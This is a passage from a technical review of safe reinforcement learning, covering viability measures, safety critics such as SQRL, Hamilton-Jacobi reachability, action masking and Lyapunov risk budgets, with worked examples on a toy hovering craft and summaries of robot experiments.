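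The Gaussian process gives a normal distribution over the measure of each pair, and the agent uses it to compute the probability that the measure is above a given level. A normal distribution also includes negative values, which a measure cannot have. The algorithm treats all the probability below zero as the probability that the pair is unviable.

The agent uses these probabilities to form two sets. The optimistic set contains every pair whose measure is positive with at least moderate probability. The cautious set requires a higher probability, and it can also require the measure to exceed some positive level. Suppose a pair has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Its measure has a 98 per cent probability of being above 0 and an 84 per cent probability of being above 0.1. If the optimistic set requires a 70 per cent probability of a measure above 0, and the cautious set requires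 a 90 per cent probability of a measure above 0.1, the pair belongs only to the optimistic set.

The agent counts viable actions with the optimistic set, which makes it less likely to write off a good state too early. It chooses its actions from the cautious set. Each step then runs as follows:

1. The agent computes both sets from its current estimate and lists the cautious actions in its present state.
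2. It takes the cautious action with the highest variance, because that is where it has most to learn.
3. If the state has no cautious action, it takes the one most likely to belong to the cautious set.
4. If the move ends in failure, it records a 0 and restarts from a random state that the cautious set covers.
5. Otherwise it measures the new state with the optimistic set and records the result for the pair it has just tried.

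The third step matters even for an agent that has always kept to the cautious set. Its estimates may have been wrong, or it may have entered a state like the weakened height 2, where the measure is high but every action lowers it.

This procedure does not use the task reward. The agent explores where it is uncertain and learns which actions are safe, but not which of them are useful. Heim and colleagues leave open how an agent should balance learning the measure against doing its task.

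### Tests on a hovering craft and a spring-legged runner

They tested the algorithm in two simulations, each with one number for the state and one for the action. These were small enough that they could compute the true viable set by brute force and check the estimate against it.

In the continuous craft, the agent gets definite information only when it hits the ground, often long after the crash has become unavoidable. The researchers made the problem harder by choosing a bad prior, so most of the pairs in the initial optimistic set were unviable. They set the confidence thresholds low at first to encourage exploration, then raised them steadily. After 250 samples, the estimate had nearly converged to the true viable set, and about 20 samples (8 per cent) had ended in a crash.

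The other simulation was a standard simplified model of running, in which a point mass bounces along on a massless spring. The mass was 80 kilograms and the leg one metre long, similar to human averages. Once per stride, at the highest point of the flight, the agent chose the angle at which the leg would land. Falling over and reversing direction both counted as failures. This time the researchers used a realistic prior. They assumed that an engineer would already know one steady way of running, so they set the prior so that only actions close to it looked safe. They took the length scales from a simulation whose spring was 20 per cent too soft. After 500 samples the agent had found a slightly conservative version of almost the whole viable set, again with a failure rate of 8 per cent, or about 40 failures.

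Both counts begin with the agent's first sample. They leave out any failures in the simulation with the softer spring, though those would not have harmed a real robot. More seriously, the researchers knew the true viable set, which they acknowledge made it easy to pick reasonable parameters for the Gaussian process, whereas picking them on a real system is a problem in itself.

It is also hard to tell how good 8 per cent is, because the paper gives no failure rate for an agent that explores without the estimated measure. The paper says that the measure greatly reduces failures, but without that baseline, a rate of 8 per cent isn't evidence of safety. In the five-height version, a craft acting at random crashes once every 11.5 steps, or on about 9 per cent of steps. The continuous craft has different dynamics and a larger unviable region, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

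Along most of the border of the runner's viable set, the measure shrinks gradually, and the agent located the border with few failures or none. Along one edge, the measure drops abruptly. The pairs beyond that edge are physically impossible, such as a stride that starts with the foot underground, and the simulation returns a failure when the agent tries one. A Gaussian process of this kind assumes that nearby points have similar values, so near the edge it kept predicting viable actions where there were none, and the agent had to fail repeatedly to learn where the edge was. The method prevents failures to the extent that the measure shrinks before they happen. If an agent walked towards a cliff on firm, level ground, the measure would not shrink until the last step, because the agent would have all its options until then.

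### Where the method stops working

Heim and colleagues can guarantee safety only once the measure has converged. They recommend the method for systems where failures are "costly but not critical", such as robots with soft parts and small or medium-sized legged robots.

Another weakness is that the Gaussian process keeps old estimates of a state's measure, even if they later turn out to be wrong. In the five-height example, the craft's first fall from height 3 receives the value 3, because height 4 still looks harmless. A table overwrites that entry the next time the craft makes the same move, but the Gaussian process retains the old sample, which keeps raising nearby estimates. Heim and colleagues suggest discarding samples that are no longer informative, but don't provide a rule for doing so.

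They also call scaling to more dimensions a key challenge. A robot with a dozen joints has far more combinations of state and action than a few hundred samples can cover. They expect to need a model of the dynamics. Another idea is to spread each update to state-action pairs that lead to similar futures, instead of pairs with similar numbers, but they consider measuring that similarity an open problem.

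Heim (2019) argues in his doctoral thesis, *Viability in State-Action Space*, that guaranteed safety would require a perfect model, which doesn't exist, so engineers should build robots that can survive occasional failures and are quick to reset. A robot could then start from an approximate viable set computed in simulation and correct it with real falls in a protected area. Besides preventing damage, staying among viable actions wastes fewer samples, because failures were common in Heim's experiments with a hopping robot leg and gave the learning algorithm very little information.

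### Learning safety only where the task leads

An agent with a particular job may not need to know the whole viable set. In *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints*, Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021) started from a given control policy that works well but is sometimes unsafe. At each step, the agent takes the permitted action closest to the one the policy proposes. It must learn to exclude only the fatal actions that are at least as close to the proposal as the closest safe action is. Massiani and colleagues call these actions the critical set. If the craft's policy already used high thrust at height 3, the critical set there would be empty, and the agent could stay just as safe without learning about the other two actions.

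A restriction provably produces the best safe version of the policy exactly when it permits the actions of that version and excludes the critical set, even if it is wrong everywhere else. The agent can explore by simply following the restricted policy, because it will eventually try any critical action that it wrongly believes to be safe.

Massiani and colleagues tested this on the continuous craft, using the Gaussian process from 2019 without the search for high variance. Over its whole training, 20 flights of at most ten steps, the agent collected 196 samples and crashed four times, a failure rate of 2 per cent. Its final restriction excluded 43 per cent of the viable set, yet its actions differed from the best safe ones by only 2 per cent of the thrust range on average. However, the agent began with a cautious estimate around a reliable operating point, and its maximum thrust was 0.8 instead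 of 0.5. Both make crashes less likely, so the drop from 8 to 2 per cent doesn't show how much the new way of exploring contributed.

When the policy was replaced with one that proposes random actions, almost every part of the viable set mattered. After 197 samples, the agent had recovered all but 9 per cent of it. An agent therefore has to learn more about safety when its task requires it to use more of the system.

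### Rewarding an agent for keeping its options open

The idea of counting viable actions returned in a different form when Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, connected it with entropy. The entropy of a policy in a given state describes how evenly it spreads its choices. It is 0 if the policy always picks the same action and ln n if it picks among n actions with equal probability. Many popular algorithms, including soft actor-critic, add an entropy bonus to the reward, mainly to encourage exploration. The agent then maximises

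G + α · S

where G is the discounted sum of rewards, S is the discounted sum of the entropies along the way, and α is a weight called the temperature.

A safe policy can choose only viable actions, so its entropy in state s is at most ln Λ(s). For the craft, this limit is ln 3 ≈ 1.10 at heights 1 and 2, and 0 at height 3. An agent that is rewarded for entropy and kept from failing therefore has a reason to avoid states with few viable actions, as well as states that lead to them.

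The effect can be very strong for a craft that may use only viable actions, receives no task reward and maximises entropy with γ = 0.9. The discounted entropy it can still collect is about 9.8 at height 1, 9.3 at height 2 and 0 at height 3. It falls from height 2 about once in 11,000 visits, whereas a craft that chose evenly among the viable actions would fall one time in three. With γ = 0.5, it falls on 16 per cent of those visits, because most of the options it loses are in a future it barely values.

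These values also differ between heights 1 and 2, while the safety measure is the same at both. Each height has three viable actions, but at height 2 one of them leads into a dead end. Massiani and colleagues describe the older measure as myopic for this reason. An agent rewarded for its number of viable actions would score as well hovering at height 2 as at height 1, although a single slip at height 2 would take away nearly all its freedom. With entropy, an action counts only to the extent that the policy is likely to take it.

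The agent doesn't know the viable set in advance, so Massiani and colleagues replace the ban on unviable actions with a failure penalty. Without the entropy bonus, a large enough finite penalty makes the best policy completely safe, as in the theorem of the previous section. With the bonus, the best policy gives every action some probability, so no finite penalty can make it completely safe. They prove that a large enough penalty still keeps the probability of each fatal action below any chosen limit. Above some finite penalty, the most likely action in every state is also safe. A designer can therefore train with the bonus and afterwards run the policy by always taking the most likely action.

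The penalty has to rise with the temperature to keep the policy safe. Massiani and colleagues tested this in a grid where the agent had to walk around a cliff. They let the agent remain in the cliff after a fall, where its actions had no effect, so it could choose freely among them and collect the full entropy bonus forever. With any fixed penalty, a high enough temperature made the policy unsafe. When the penalty was large enough, higher temperatures produced routes that stayed further from the edge and took longer to reach the goal.

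They also trained soft actor-critic on two simulated machines, a pendulum and a one-legged hopping robot. The pendulum started upright, and the reward grew as it leaned closer to 40 degrees, an angle from which its motor was too weak to bring it back. Training had no disturbances. For the tests, the researchers removed the policy's own randomness and added random noise to its actions. The table shows how often the agents avoided failure, averaged over 25 training runs with 100 test episodes each. Motor commands ranged from −2 to 2 for the pendulum and from −1 to 1 for the hopper, so noise of 2 for the pendulum or 1 for the hopper was as large as the strongest command.

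| Temperature | Pendulum, noise up to 1 | Pendulum, noise up to 2 | Hopper, noise up to 0.5 | Hopper, noise up to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16% | 0% | 31% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 42% | 54% | 14% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 63% | 92% | 42% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 61% | 83% | 48% |

All these figures describe policies after training. Nothing restricted the agents' actions while they learned, and they could discover the penalty only by failing. Massiani and colleagues don't report how many times the agents failed. Their method makes the finished policy more tolerant of errors, whereas the 2019 algorithm tries to prevent failures during training.

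The link between entropy and tolerance to noise rests on experiments and an informal argument, since the theorems concern the penalty and the effect of raising the temperature. The hopper's results varied widely from run to run. At a temperature of 1.0 it failed in 11 per cent of episodes even without noise, compared with almost none at 0.8. Greater robustness also came with lower reward on both machines. As the temperature rose, the pendulum stayed closer to upright and the hopper moved more slowly. In some runs at high temperatures, the hopper learned to stand still and collected only the reward for staying upright.

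## Can the chance of failing be learned like a Q-value?

A safety critic predicts the chance that the agent will fail after taking an action, whereas the safety measure counts the safe actions available in a state. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) introduced a safety-critic method, SQRL (Safety Q-functions for Reinforcement Learning), in *Learning to be Safe*. The designer only has to supply a label I(s), which is 1 if state s is a failure and 0 otherwise. It is much easier to recognise that a robot has fallen over than to write down in advance which situations lead to a fall.

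### A Bellman equation for failure

A Bellman equation expresses the value of an action through the values of the actions that follow it. The update rule of Q-learning comes from such an equation for reward. SQRL uses one for failure:

Q_safe(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) · γ_safe · E[ Q_safe(s′, a′) ]

E stands for the average over the possible next states s′ and the actions a′ that the policy might choose there. A failed state has the value 1 and ends the episode. If an action is certain to lead to failure t steps later, its value is γ_safe^t. This value is the discounted risk ρ that Massiani and colleagues multiplied by a penalty and subtracted from the reward. SQRL keeps the risk separate from the reward and compares it with a safety threshold ε, so a high task reward cannot outweigh it.

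Srinivasan and colleagues call the result a discounted probability of failure, but it can be far from the true probability. A craft that acts at random is certain to crash eventually from any height, yet with γ_safe = 0.8, the critic's value for hovering at height 1 is only 0.12. This value can be read as the chance of crashing before a random cutoff that has a 20 per cent probability of ending the flight at each step, and so comes after five steps on average.

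Without the discount, every action of the randomly acting craft would have the value 1, so the values would not distinguish good actions from bad ones. But the discount also hides inevitable failures that are far away, as it does in limits on discounted cost. With SQRL's default settings of γ_safe = 0.7 and ε = 0.1, an inevitable failure seven steps ahead has a value of 0.7⁷ ≈ 0.08. This is below ε, so the action that causes the failure is allowed.

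Suppose again that the craft could delay its crash for ten steps after leaving the viability kernel. With γ_safe = 0.8, the fatal action at height 3 would have a value of 0.8¹¹ ≈ 0.086, so a threshold of 0.1 would allow it. One step later, every action would have a value of at least 0.107 and exceed the threshold, but the crash would already be unavoidable.

### Whose future behaviour does the critic predict?

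The equation averages over the actions the policy will choose later, so the same action can look safe or dangerous depending on the policy. The table gives the critic's values for a craft that chooses its later actions at random, with γ_safe = 0.8.

| Height | Fall | Low thrust | High thrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

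High thrust at height 3 is safe, but its value is still 0.47 because a craft that acts at random will probably take a fatal action on one of its next moves. Every entry exceeds 0.1, so at that threshold the critic rules out all twelve actions. If the craft takes only viable actions from then on, all seven viable pairs have the value 0, and the two fatal actions at height 3 still have the value 0.64.

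A threshold of 0.5 would separate viable from fatal actions even in the table above. But the designer would have to know the viable set to choose that threshold, and the right threshold would change as the policy improved.

In SQRL, the critic evaluates the policy that it restricts. This policy gives zero probability to every action whose value is above ε and rescales the probabilities of the rest. The definition is circular, but repeated updates can resolve the circularity. Suppose the critic starts with the values in the table. No action at height 3 passes the threshold, so SQRL takes the action with the lowest value, which is high thrust. The critic now predicts the chance of failing for a craft that hovers. Each update multiplies the value of high thrust by 0.8, and after seven updates it has dropped from 0.47 to just below 0.1.

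Srinivasan and colleagues' implementation departs from this. They found that early in training the critic predicted that most actions would fail and rejected many good ones, so they drew the next action from the unrestricted policy when computing the right-hand side of the equation. As a result, the craft's value for hovering at height 3 stays above 0.1 until the unrestricted policy chooses high thrust there more than 95 per cent of the time. Until then, the craft follows the lowest values in the table, climbs to height 1 and stays there, where it is safe but earns nothing. To limit this overestimation of risk, Srinivasan and colleagues trained the critic on a small store of recent episodes, so that mistakes from the start of training would not affect its estimates for the current policy.

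Pessimism can also reduce the number of crashes. Suppose all estimates start at 0 and the craft crashes once by falling from height 4. If the critic averages over random actions, height 4 now has a value of 0.8/3 ≈ 0.27, and the next update gives falling from height 3 a value of 0.21, which is above the threshold. If the critic averages only over the permitted actions, the craft must first crash with both thrusts as well, as it did when it learned the safety measure.

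### Pre-training where failures do little harm

SQRL trains in two phases. The agent first pre-trains on an easier task in a setting where failures are acceptable, such as a simulator. It uses soft actor-critic, whose entropy bonus encourages it to try many actions, including unsafe ones. Between rounds of practice, it runs a few episodes with the restricted policy and trains the safety critic on them. In these episodes it prefers actions just below the threshold, where a wrong estimate would matter most. The designer also tunes γ_safe and ε during pre-training, because trying bad settings on the real task would be dangerous.

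In the fine-tuning phase, the agent learns the target task. At each step it draws several candidate actions from its policy, discards those whose estimated risk is above the threshold, and picks one of the rest, favouring those with higher probability under the policy. The training objective also includes a Lagrangian term that pushes the unrestricted policy towards actions with low estimated risk.

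Srinivasan and colleagues tested SQRL in three simulated environments. In the first, an agent with noisy movements had to reach a goal, either over a narrow bridge between two lava pits or by a longer way around. With SQRL, it fell into the lava about 1 per cent of the time during fine-tuning. In the second, a four-legged robot that had learned to run at 0.3 metres per second had to reach 0.4. It fell about 5 per cent of the time with SQRL, and roughly three times as often with soft actor-critic, which had the same pre-training but no safety critic. If the 5 per cent is a share of episodes, it amounts to at least 50 falls, because the robot trained for 500,000 steps in episodes of up to 500 steps.

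The third task was to rotate a cube in a five-fingered robot hand 1.5 times as far as in pre-training. SQRL dropped the cube less often than any other method, but unrestricted soft actor-critic earned more reward. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute SQRL's lower reward to excessive caution. On the quadruped, SQRL learned faster and more steadily than the unrestricted agent, whose performance dropped whenever it tried a new policy that made it fall.

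All these figures exclude failures during pre-training, which lasted 500,000 steps for the quadruped and a million for the cube, at least as long as the default fine-tuning phase. The comparison with rival methods is fair because they went through the same two phases. But the low failure rates are little evidence that a robot with no simulator or safe practice area would rarely fail, because its critic would still have to learn from failures.

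A further test on the lava task varied the threshold. At ε = 0.05 the agent took the long way around, and at 0.2 it crossed the bridge. The threshold therefore controls how much risk the agent accepts, but it is not a failure rate, because future failures are discounted. At the listed discount of 0.65 for this environment, even a certain fall four steps ahead has a value of only 0.18, which is below the 0.2 threshold.

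### Four assumptions behind the safety theorem

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that every policy the agent goes through during fine-tuning has a discounted failure probability below ε. Unlike the theorem on penalties, this one concerns the learning process itself. It rests on four assumptions, which they make for the proof and not for the experiments:

1. After pre-training, the critic is exactly right about every state-action pair that the agent has experienced.
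2. Any action that can lead straight to a failure state does so with a probability greater than ε.
3. The pre-training data cover all states and actions that occur in fine-tuning.
4. Every state that has not failed offers an action that can lead to another such state.

The second assumption is needed because the critic evaluates the pre-trained policy, while fine-tuning changes the policy. For example, suppose a manoeuvre destroys the craft one time in twenty. If the pre-trained policy would behave safely afterwards, the critic gives the manoeuvre a value of 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, well below 0.1. A new policy could then repeat the manoeuvre at every step. Each action would pass, but the new policy's discounted risk would be 0.04/(1 − 0.76) ≈ 0.17, and it would be certain to crash eventually.

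The craft violates the fourth assumption at height 4. In a deterministic system, this assumption means that there are no unviable states. An agent could then continue forever just by avoiding immediate crashes, without a critic that looks further ahead. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the situations where a safety critic is most useful. The first and third assumptions are also hard to meet with a neural network and a new task, and Srinivasan and colleagues name unfamiliar inputs to the critic as an open problem.

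### Learning the worst future margin

Control engineers had a different way of scoring safety, called Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. It replaces the yes/no label with a margin g(s), such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, which is positive in safe states and negative in the failure set. The value of a state is the smallest margin the system will ever reach if it acts as safely as possible. A positive value means the system can stay safe forever, so the states with positive values form the viability kernel.

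The traditional method computes these values on a grid over all states, which grows exponentially with the number of state variables. In *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019) showed how to learn the values with Q-learning instead. They checked the results against exact solutions, then applied the method to simulated systems with up to 18 state variables.

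The craft's margin is the number of levels it is above the ground, or −1 after a crash. The table gives the smallest margin from now on if the craft takes the action and then behaves as safely as possible.

| Height | Present margin | Fall | Low thrust | High thrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The signs of the margins separate viable from fatal actions, as the safety critic does when it evaluates the restricted policy. Their sizes add information that the critic lacks. All seven viable actions have a failure probability of 0, but their margins range from 2 to 4, so a designer can require the craft to stay at least three levels above the ground. Margins also provide information before the first crash. Until then, every yes/no label is the same, but the margin for a flight that dips to height 3 and recovers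 shows that the craft came within two levels of the ground.

The margin measures distance, not how many safe actions the craft has left. Hovering at height 3 has a comfortable margin of 2, although only one safe action remains there. Someone also has to define the margin. At height 4 it is still positive, so the craft has to crash to learn that a crash is unavoidable from there.

The values in the table satisfy V(s) = min{ g(s), max V(s′) }, where the maximum runs over the actions. An agent cannot rely on this equation for learning, because wrong values can satisfy it too. A wrong −1 at height 3 would persist, just like a wrong zero in the safety measure. Fisac and colleagues solved this by adding a discount:

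V(s) = (1 − γ) · g(s) + γ · min{ g(s), max V(s′) }

Each update now mixes in some of the present margin. With γ = 0.8, the wrong value at height 3 rises from −1 to −0.4, then to 0.08, and approaches the correct value of 2. In general, every update shrinks the gap between any two sets of estimates by at least the factor γ, so the estimates can settle on only one solution. An update with this property is a contraction, and ordinary Q-learning also relies on this property to converge.

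Discounting again distorts the values. With γ = 0.8, falling from height 3 has a value of only −0.08. With γ = 0.7 the value is positive, 0.32, so the fatal action looks safe. Engineers therefore raise γ towards 1 during training. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) criticises earlier discounted versions for changing the meaning of the values, and proposes an equation meant to preserve the border between safe and unsafe states.

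Because Fisac and colleagues take the maximum over actions, their value describes the safest possible future, and a poor policy does not lower it. The agent benefits only if it can carry out that safest behaviour when it needs to. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, including Fisac and SQRL's Eysenbach, combined the two approaches in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They learn a worst-margin value for the policy the agent is following and use it as a ceiling on the task value. On eleven simulated tasks with hostile disturbances, the trained policies averaged at most 0.03 violations per episode. In the hopping task, the agent earned 3,267 points, while an agent with a separate safety filter earned 1,170 with no violations. These results come from tests after training, so they do not include failures during learning.

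### Warnings that come too late

The update uses information from only one step ahead, so a failure is slow to affect the values of earlier states. In *λ-Reachability*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this on a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 37 movable joints. They trained a walking policy, then learned worst-margin values for it from recorded runs in which something pushed the robot off balance. For each run that ended in a violation, they measured how much of the time before the violation the value had already given a warning.

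In simulation on flat ground, the discounted one-step method warned for only 22 per cent of that time and classified 49 per cent of the doomed states as safe. Chen and colleagues replaced the single step with a random number of steps, 100 on average, and used the worst margin over those steps. This raised the warning time to 99.98 per cent and cut the share of missed states to 0.2 per cent. Both versions learn from the same kind of data, so the difference comes from how quickly information about a failure reaches earlier states. Chen and colleagues trained their version for only 2,000 updates, and a slower method might catch up with more updates.

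The advantage shrank on the real robot. When researchers pushed the robot, the new method warned for 81 per cent of the available time and the old one for 62 per cent. When they threw balls at it, the figures were 74 and 14 per cent. The new method still missed 20 per cent of the doomed states in the first test and 31 per cent in the second. The study tested only prediction, since nothing restricted the robot's actions. The new method also needed many failures to learn from. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, identifies this need for many samples as a difficulty when an agent has few attempts and must stay safe throughout.

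### Predicting only the near future

One can also learn the chance of failing without Bellman equations, by recording whether a failure followed. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) labels each recorded moment as safe if the robot does not fail within the next H steps, and trains a neural network to predict the label. The horizon is called receding because it moves forward with the robot. The weight given to a failure shrinks by 5 per cent for each step into the window, because it is less certain that the present state caused a later failure.

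For the craft, H = 2 is enough to catch the fatal moves at height 3. A longer window makes the label depend more on what the policy does later, which brings back the problem of whose behaviour the critic is predicting.

Falls become rare as the policy improves, and a network trained only on recent data might no longer predict them well. Ju and colleagues therefore store safe and unsafe moments separately and take four-fifths of each training batch from the unsafe store. This makes the predicted risk of failure higher than the true risk. If one recorded moment in ten were unsafe, the resampling alone would multiply the predicted odds of failure by 36, and a state with a true risk of 5 per cent would appear to have a risk of about 65 per cent.

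Five networks predict safety independently. The method averages the lowest 40 per cent of their estimates, in effect the lowest two, so that one overconfident network cannot cause a state to be treated as safe. When the predicted safety drops too far, a filter changes the robot's action by the smallest amount that should correct it. The filter also runs during training, and the policy learns to propose actions that need little correction.

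Ju and colleagues trained a simulated Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, on flat ground and tested it there and on uneven terrain, with random errors in its actions or sudden pushes. The robot completed more episodes with their method than with PPO alone, which collapsed even when action errors were rare, and generally more than with PPO plus a filter that looks one step ahead. They tried horizons of 1, 10, 25 and 50 steps, and 25 steps (half a second) worked best overall. With 50 steps, the critic was harder to train and often too cautious, so the robot earned less reward and sometimes even fell more.

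Ju and colleagues also compared the critic with the fall predictor from SafeFall, an earlier system for humanoid robots. On flat ground under pushes, the critic warned of a failure 30 steps ahead on average, compared with 12 for SafeFall's predictor. The critic misclassified 8 per cent of unsafe episodes as safe, compared with 17 per cent for SafeFall, but raised more false alarms, 7 per cent against 2. The reported accuracy is 62 per cent for both, but these error rates would imply more than 80, so the comparison needs some caution. They tested only trained policies and don't count the falls during training, although the critic depends on those falls for its store of unsafe examples.

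## How does Q-learning change when unsafe actions are ruled out?

A safety critic only predicts failures. To prevent them, the agent has to act on the predictions. The simplest way is an action mask, which, before the agent chooses, removes actions whose predicted risk of failure exceeds the safety threshold. SQRL uses its critic this way. A mask changes which actions the agent tries, and it should also change how the agent values the remaining actions, though this second change is easier to overlook.

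### Two tables and a mask

The agent keeps the task Q-function Q(s, a) in one table and a risk estimate R(s, a) in another. Both start at 0. An action is permitted if its risk is at most the safety threshold τ. Each step then runs as follows:

1. The agent lists the permitted actions in its state s.
2. With probability ε it picks one of them at random. Otherwise it takes the permitted action with the highest Q-value.
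3. It carries out this action a and observes the reward r, the next state s′ and a label that marks s′ as a failure or not.
4. It updates one entry in each table.

The two updates are:

R(s, a) ← R(s, a) + α · ( γ · f − R(s, a) )

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · ( r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) )

In the first, f is 1 if s′ is a failure and otherwise the lowest risk of any action in s′. The table therefore describes the safest course open to the agent, as do the worst-margin values of Fisac and colleagues. In the second, the maximum is taken only over the permitted actions in s′, and it is 0 if there are none or if the flight has ended.

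With τ = 0.1, α = 0.5 and γ = 0.8, the craft needs five crashes, as with the safety measure, one for each pair outside the viable set. A single update masks each pair, since it gives an action at height 4 a risk of 0.4 and, once all three actions there have that risk, gives a fatal action at height 3 a risk of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.16. After these five crashes the craft never crashes again, however long it explores, whereas under a failure penalty its random actions kept causing crashes.

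A robot with millions of fatal pairs would need an estimate that generalises from one to the next.

*Safe Wasserstein Constrained Deep Q-Learning* (2020) describes an agent that learns a constraint function alongside its Q-function. Instead of assuming at first that everything is safe, the agent shifts the estimated boundary into the safe region by an offset and explores only inside the resulting set, which is smaller than the true safe set. This caution means it earns less reward early in training, but better actions become available as the offset shrinks.

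Once the mask is fixed, the agent also has to keep trying only the permitted state-action pairs, instead of all of them, to learn the right values.

A mask doesn't keep the agent out of dead ends. Falling from height 2 is viable, so the craft sometimes does it while exploring. With ε = 0.1, it drops to height 3 after about 61 steps on average, then hovers there without harm or reward until the flight ends. A designer could end flights after a fixed time, or use the stricter level of the safety measure, which excludes that fall but still allows the best plan.

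### Which actions the update should count

An easy mistake is to mask the agent's choices but leave the ordinary update alone, with its maximum over all actions. The agent then values a state by what it could earn there if nothing were forbidden. For the craft at height 2, with γ = 0.8, the two versions of the update lead to these values:

| Action at height 2 | Maximum over all actions | Maximum over permitted actions |
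|---|---|---|
| Fall | 2.44 | 1.00 |
| Low thrust | 1.95 | 1.78 |
| High thrust | 2.36 | 2.22 |

The 2.44 is 1 for the fall itself plus 0.8 × 1.8 for diving on from height 3 to the ground. But the mask forbids that dive, so after falling to height 3 the craft can only hover and earns nothing more. With the masked maximum, height 3 is worth 0 and falling is worth 1, so the craft climbs back to height 1 instead.

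The masked agent no longer dives, but the misleading 1.8 can be left over from unrestricted training or from the crashes that taught the agent its mask. If the update uses the unmasked maximum, the five crashes always leave exactly 1.8 in the table with α = 1, and at most 1.29 with α = 0.5. In the second case, falling from height 2 looks worth at most 2.03, and the craft stays up despite the faulty update. A designer could easily miss the error in such a test. The error changes the craft's behavior once the leftover value exceeds about 1.53. A neural network could also produce a value that high if it overestimates an action the agent never tries.

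*Deep Constrained Q-learning* (Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar example. The best path is worth 3 but passes through an unsafe state. An agent with the unmasked update heads for that path, is blocked just before the unsafe state, and can then only take a path worth 1. With the masked update, the agent takes a different safe path worth 2.

They then added more and more tempting but unsafe paths and compared the masked update with ordinary Q-learning that received a reward of minus infinity in unsafe states. The masked agent needed 25 per cent fewer samples with one such path and up to 90 per cent fewer with ten, because it never had to learn the values of the forbidden paths. The mask identified the unsafe states from the start, so the experiment measures the benefit of a correct mask but not the failures that might occur while learning one.

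Kalweit and colleagues also mask actions based on their effects over a fixed number of steps. For example, a driving agent might have to make fewer than two lane changes in ten seconds. The agent learns a separate cost estimate for each horizon. The one-step estimate predicts the immediate cost, and the h-step estimate adds the immediate cost to the estimate for h − 1 steps in the next state, assuming that the agent takes its best permitted action there. The sum needs no discount, so it is a plain count. They prove that the approach finds the best deterministic policy when the agent alternates between fully evaluating its policy and improving it, but leave the analysis of the Q-learning version to future work.

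### Weighing risk against reward

Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, kept a value table and a risk table fifteen years before SQRL. Their risk is the undiscounted probability of ending in an error state. Instead of masking risky actions, their agent prefers the action with the highest

ξ · Q(s, a) − R(s, a)

where ξ is a weight. Both tables assume that the agent will take this preferred action in the next state, so they always describe the same policy. At a low weight the craft would hover at height 3, and falling from height 2 would again be worth only 1.

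Learning starts with ξ = 0, so at first the agent learns only to avoid errors. If even the resulting policy exceeds the designer's risk limit, the limit cannot be met. Otherwise the algorithm raises ξ step by step, letting the values settle each time, until the risk in one of the relevant states exceeds the limit.

If risk and reward have the same discount factor, a weight of ξ gives the same best policies as a failure penalty of 1/ξ. The algorithm therefore begins with an infinite penalty and lowers it. The craft at height 3 would start diving once ξ passed about 0.36, which matches the penalty of 2.81 found earlier. A Lagrangian method that starts with a multiplier of zero instead begins with policies that break the limit and moves toward ones that meet it.

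Geibel and Wysotzki tried the algorithm on a six-by-six grid with error states along two edges and two goals, one of them close to the error states. The agent went in a direction it had not chosen on 21 per cent of moves, and the limit on risk was 0.13. The safest policy sent the agent to the distant goal from some places and had an average value of 0.442. The most rewarding policy had an average value of 0.46 but exceeded the risk limit in two states. The algorithm stopped at ξ = 0.64 with a policy between the two that kept every state within the limit.

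They call the algorithm heuristic. When the two discount factors differ, as they did in this test, the values may oscillate forever, although here they settled because the step size shrank. The grid results also describe only the learned policies. During training, the agent had to enter error states to learn where they were, even in the phase when its only objective was to avoid them.

### A budget of risk for every state

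A constrained Markov decision process with a positive limit raises a different problem, because the limit applies to a whole run while a mask rules out actions one step at a time. If the agent may hit five obstacles on average per run, the mask must depend on how much of that allowance the agent can use up in its present state.

Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, solve this with a Lyapunov function, a tool from control theory that engineers use to prove that a system is stable. Here the function L(s) is a budget for the harm the agent may still cause from state s onwards. It has to satisfy

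L(s) ≥ c(s) + E[ L(s′) ]

in every state when the agent follows a known baseline policy. c(s) is the cost in the present state, and E averages over the next states. The budget is 0 where the run ends, and the budget in the starting state must not exceed the limit d.

The agent may switch to any policy that satisfies the same inequality in every state. At each step, the cost plus the average remaining budget is at most the previous budget. The total cost of a run is therefore at most d on average.

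The smallest valid budget is the harm the baseline would cause, but it leaves the agent little room to improve. Chow and colleagues therefore spread the unused part of the limit over the run. Suppose the limit is 5 hits and the baseline would take 1 hit on average over 40 steps. The unused 4 hits then add 4/40 = 0.1 to the budget for each remaining step. A state from which the baseline would take 0.5 more hits on average, with 20 steps left, has a budget of 0.5 + 2 = 2.5. If the baseline's move leads to a state with a budget of 2.4 and a risky shortcut leads to one with 3.0, the agent may take the shortcut with probability up to one sixth. The rule lets the agent mix actions in a definite proportion, which a fixed penalty cannot do.

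This depends on a baseline policy that already respects the limit. Even a baseline that is safe on its usual route can make the mask too strict elsewhere. With d = 0, a craft that always fires high thrust would be a good baseline. It never crashes from heights 1 to 3, and the resulting budgets permit all seven viable pairs from there. A craft that always fires low thrust is just as safe when it starts at height 1, but it would crash from height 3, so the budgets would forbid falling from height 2.

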